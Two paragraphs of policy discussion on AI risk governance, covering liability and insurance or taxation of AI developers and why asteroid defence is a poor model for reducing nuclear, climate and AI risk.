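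Liability is more promising for AI than for nuclear war in one respect, because people can sue a company far more easily than a state. Lawmakers could also require AI developers to hold enough money or insurance to pay for a large accident, and tax them for the expected harm beyond that. Setting the tax would require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

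Asteroid defence differs from nuclear, climate and AI risk in one way that makes it a poor model for them: nobody loses money when astronomers find an asteroid. Oil companies lose customers when emissions fall, arms manufacturers lose contracts when arsenals shrink, and AI companies may lose sales if they have to delay a release. Efforts to reduce AI risk also lack an agreed measure of progress comparable to the share of asteroids found. An auditor can confirm that a company has a monitoring team, but nobody yet knows how to measure the team's effect on the risk of losing control of AI.
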